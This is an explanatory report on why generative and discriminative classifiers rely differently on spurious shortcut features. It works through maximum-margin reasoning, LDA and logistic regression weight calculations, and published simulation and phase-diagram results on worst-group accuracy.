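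In the cow photographs, the core feature would be the animal's shape, the spurious feature would be the background, and the noise features would be stray pixels. The worst group is the 10% of examples in which the spurious feature is misleading. Li and colleagues start with σ = 0.15, which is small enough that the core feature alone is sufficient to classify practically every example.

Their generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), as in Efron's comparison. It models the features within each label as normally distributed, with the same spread for both labels. Their discriminative classifier is logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. Both predict the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the features, so the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight measures how much each relies on the shortcut.

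### Why logistic regression takes the shortcut

With more features than examples, some weighted sum will separate the training labels perfectly. Logistic regression can then always lower its loss by enlarging the weights, so they keep growing during training, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin (y times its score) of at least 1.

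Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used a similar simulation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* to explain why this solution can rely on the shortcut, which leaves fewer examples to memorise. When there are many noise features, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so adding a multiple of one example's noise to the weights raises that example's margin and barely affects the rest. This memorises the example but increases the sum of squared weights, so other things being equal, the solution memorises as little as possible.

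The calculation in this example is original to this report. Suppose there are 32 training examples, and the shortcut agrees with the label y in 29 of them. The core feature equals y exactly, and there are 1,022 noise features with variance 0.36, so the squared noise values in each example add up to about 368. Classifying by the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Memorising one example through its noise adds about 1/368 to the sum, and memorising all 32 adds about 0.087. Fitting the training set through noise therefore takes less than a tenth of the sum of squared weights that the core feature needs, although the noise is useless on new examples.

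The cheapest solution mixes all three kinds of feature. If a is the core weight and s the spurious weight, it minimises

a² + s² + [29(1 − a − sB)² + 3(1 − a + sB)²] / 368

The terms in brackets are the squared margins that have to come from noise. The table shows the solution and its accuracy on new examples for two shortcut sizes.

| B | Core contribution to the score, a | Shortcut contribution, sB | Accuracy where the shortcut agrees | Accuracy where it misleads | Overall |
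|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 81% | 54% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 99.9% | 1% | 90% |

A larger shortcut needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the maximum-margin solution uses it more. That improves overall accuracy but ruins accuracy on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a related result for a core feature that is noisier than the shortcut. A model that uses the core feature must then memorise a share of all the examples, while one that uses the shortcut need only memorise the minority. Discarding majority examples helps, but giving minority examples more weight in the loss does not, because the maximum-margin solution stays the same. On CelebA, large networks trained with extra weight on rare groups had a worst-group error above 60%. Training on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the data reduced it to 15.1%.

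### When the core feature is perfect

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that a model does not need a shortcut in the simplest case, where the core feature equals the label y and there are no noise features. The maximum-margin solution then gives the shortcut no weight, however often it agrees with the label.

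Real images differ because separating them by their core features takes larger weights as the training set grows. Separating only the few minority examples takes much smaller ones. It is then cheaper to use the shortcut for the majority and the core features for the minority. For B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

spurious weight ≥ 1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖)

where ‖w_min‖ and ‖w_all‖ are the lengths of the smallest core-only weights that separate the minority and the whole training set. If the first is a twenty-fifth of the second, the spurious weight is at least 0.6.

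Nagarajan and colleagues found a second cause, which operates even when the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut. Early in training, every example affects the weights about equally, so the majority increases the weight on the shortcut. Later training corrects this, but the shortcut's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. To isolate this effect in neural networks, they duplicated majority images until the majority outnumbered the minority by ten to one. The copies do not change the maximum-margin solution, but the networks relied more on the shortcut.

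Having more examples than features does not prevent the problem either. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 300 features, including a core feature that predicted the label perfectly and a shortcut ten times as large. The model fitted the training set perfectly, but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

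Their remedy is a different loss, which pushes every example towards the same margin instead of rewarding ever larger margins. A shortcut raises some margins and lowers others, so it cannot make them equal. They prove that only the core feature can do so in their simulation when there are more examples than features. On several image and text tasks, losses of this kind matched or beat methods for countering shortcuts that need more computation. These models still learn p(y|x), so at least part of the hypothesised weakness of discriminative models comes from their usual loss.

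### The same problem with unlimited data

This part considers the case where neither classifier is limited by a small sample. The calculation is also this reference's own. It leaves out the noise features and sets B = 1.

The two remaining features are independent within each label, so LDA weights each one by the difference between its means for the two labels, divided by its variance within a label. For the core feature, this weight is 2/σ². The spurious feature averages 0.8 when y is +1 and −0.8 when y is −1, a difference of 1.6. Its variance within each label is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.44.

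With unlimited data and training time, logistic regression also gives the core feature a weight of 2/σ². It gives the spurious feature a weight equal to the logarithm of the true odds, log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, or about 2.2.

At σ = 0.15 the core weight is 88.9. The ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.05 for LDA and 0.02 for logistic regression, and both classify almost everything correctly, with or without a misleading shortcut. LDA's advantage at small σ is therefore a finite-sample effect that disappears once logistic regression has enough data.

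At σ = 0.6 the core weight falls to 5.56, and the ratios rise to 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose the label is +1 but the spurious feature is −1. LDA is right only if the core feature exceeds 0.8. The core feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so this happens about 63% of the time. Logistic regression is right if the core feature exceeds 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time.

| Classifier at σ = 0.6 | Weight ratio | Shortcut agrees | Shortcut misleads | Overall |
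|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95.2% |
| Ideal logistic regression | 0.4 | 99% | 84% | 97.5% |
| LDA | 0.8 | 99.9% | 63% | 96.2% |

Ideal logistic regression also loses accuracy when the shortcut is misleading. More data from the same source would not help, because using the shortcut is optimal for that source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off between reliance on a shortcut and in-distribution error.

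LDA does worse still because its model of the input is wrong: it fits a bell curve for each label to a feature that takes only two values. When the spurious feature is 1, these curves imply odds of e^4.44, or about 85 to 1, that the label is +1, but the true odds are 9 to 1. The error grows with the strength of the shortcut. If the shortcut agreed with the label 60% of the time, LDA would give it a weight of 0.42 and ideal logistic regression 0.41. At 99%, the weights would be 49.5 and 4.6.

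A generative classifier with the right model of the input avoids this mistake, and with unlimited data it agrees with logistic regression. Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, derives versions of LDA for nine kinds of distribution. The version for two-valued features gives the shortcut a weight of log 9, the same as ideal logistic regression.

A generative model can be accurate in distribution even when its model of the inputs is wrong. In Lakkapragada's simulations on skewed and count data, ordinary LDA was nearly as accurate as the correct model, but on one of the distributions its probabilities remained poorly calibrated even with 10,000 examples. In the table above, LDA trails logistic regression by only 1.3 points overall, but by 21 points where the shortcut is misleading.

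LDA's small-sample advantage may not come from modelling the input. With two labels, linear regression gives weights in the same proportions as LDA whenever the estimated covariance (the table of how the features vary together) has an inverse. Linear regression is discriminative, since it picks the weights that bring the score closest to y in squared error. At σ = 0.6 its weights are 0.5 and 0.4, again a ratio of 0.8. Squared error penalises margins both above and below 1, much like the losses that Puli and colleagues recommend. Comparing LDA with logistic regression therefore cannot separate the effect of modelling x from that of a loss that favours even margins.

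### What the simulation found

Li and colleagues first compared the classifiers with 1,026 features, σ = 0.15 and a noise variance of 0.36. In-distribution accuracy was about the same, but LDA did much better on the minority, where the shortcut misled. LDA's accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, while logistic regression's was far lower on the minority. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise than LDA did.

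*Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) explains that the advantage Efron proved for LDA on normal data generally grows with the distance between the two labels, measured in standard deviations. For the core feature, that distance is 2/σ, or 13.3 at σ = 0.15 and 3.3 at σ = 0.6. Efron's theorem does not cover the two-valued shortcut.

When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA became consistently worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution, the same ordering as in the hand calculation. They conclude that generative classifiers rely more on features that predict the label consistently. LDA does this because its formula divides each feature's weight by that feature's variance within a label. This helps if the core feature is the most consistent one, but a sharply defined background could be more consistent than an animal photographed from many angles.

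Li and colleagues do not say how they inverted LDA's covariance matrix, which affects the results for very small samples. With fewer examples than features, the matrix has no ordinary inverse, so the software must use a substitute. One common substitute adds a tiny constant to every variance. LDA then gives all the training examples with the same label the same score, as the maximum-margin solution does in the 32-example illustration, so the two classifiers would nearly coincide. Another substitute first divides each feature by its spread within a label, which favours the steady core feature from the start. LDA's success with 16 examples may therefore be partly due to which substitute the software used.

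### Mapping the winners

To see how the properties interact, Li and colleagues drew what they call generalisation phase diagrams. Each is a map with the shortcut's size B on one axis and the noise variance on the other, and its colour shows which classifier does better at each point. The main maps use 32 training examples and 1,024 features, with a separate map for each value of σ. They found four regions and matched the five real datasets to them:

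| | Generative better in distribution | Discriminative better in distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative better out of distribution** | Typically strong noise. Waterbirds and FMoW | Moderate noise and a fairly strong shortcut. CelebA and CivilComments |
| **Discriminative better out of distribution** | Very rare | Weak noise. None of the five datasets |

They place Camelyon on the border between the two upper regions. Strong noise hurts logistic regression because it makes the training examples easy to memorise. In the upper right region, the noise is strong enough to cause some overfitting, but the shortcut keeps in-distribution accuracy high, as in the 32-example illustration with B = 3. As σ rises from one map to the next, LDA relies more on the shortcut and the noise.

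Li and colleagues observe that neither method is always better. But B and the noise variance have no upper limit, so they argue that generative classifiers should do comparatively better as either grows. For B, this holds only when data is limited. With unlimited data, doubling B halves the spurious weight of both classifiers and leaves their predictions unchanged.

Li and colleagues assigned each real dataset to a region according to which classifier had done better on it, without measuring its noise or the strength of its shortcut, so the placements describe the results but don't test the maps. Estimating those two properties on a new dataset, and then predicting which classifier will do better, would show whether the maps are useful. The placement of CivilComments is also uncertain, since the results of Kasa, Raavi and colleagues would put it in the lower right region.

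### A simulation with the opposite result

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues also built their own version of the simulation, because they considered LDA and logistic regression a poor pair to compare. LDA has an exact formula that suits normally distributed data, while logistic regression's weights are fitted step by step. They instead trained two small neural networks in the same way, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one, of a type called MADE, with 18,440. The MADE network predicted each feature from the label and the features before it.

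The core feature was again normally distributed and the shortcut again agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the shortcut's values were now spread around two centres. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than MADE at every training-set size. As the number of noise features rose from 2 to 64, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only slightly. When both networks were transformers, the discriminative one again had higher worst-group accuracy.

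This is better evidence about neural networks than the comparison of LDA with logistic regression, because the networks are similar in size and training. But MADE describes each feature, given the label and the earlier features, by a single bell curve. The shortcut has two peaks, one for the 90% of examples where it agrees with the label and one for the rest, so MADE's input model is wrong in much the same way as LDA's. The transformer version also uses single bell curves.

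The wrong shape does not obviously explain why noise did so much damage, since a bell curve is the right model for the noise features. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues attribute the damage to the need to model every feature, including irrelevant ones. A flexible network can learn slightly different noise distributions for the two labels, and these errors add up across features. LDA also has to model noise features, yet it handled about a thousand of them at σ = 0.15. Replacing MADE's single bell curves with mixtures of two would show how much of its failure comes from modelling the shortcut wrongly and how much from having to model noise.
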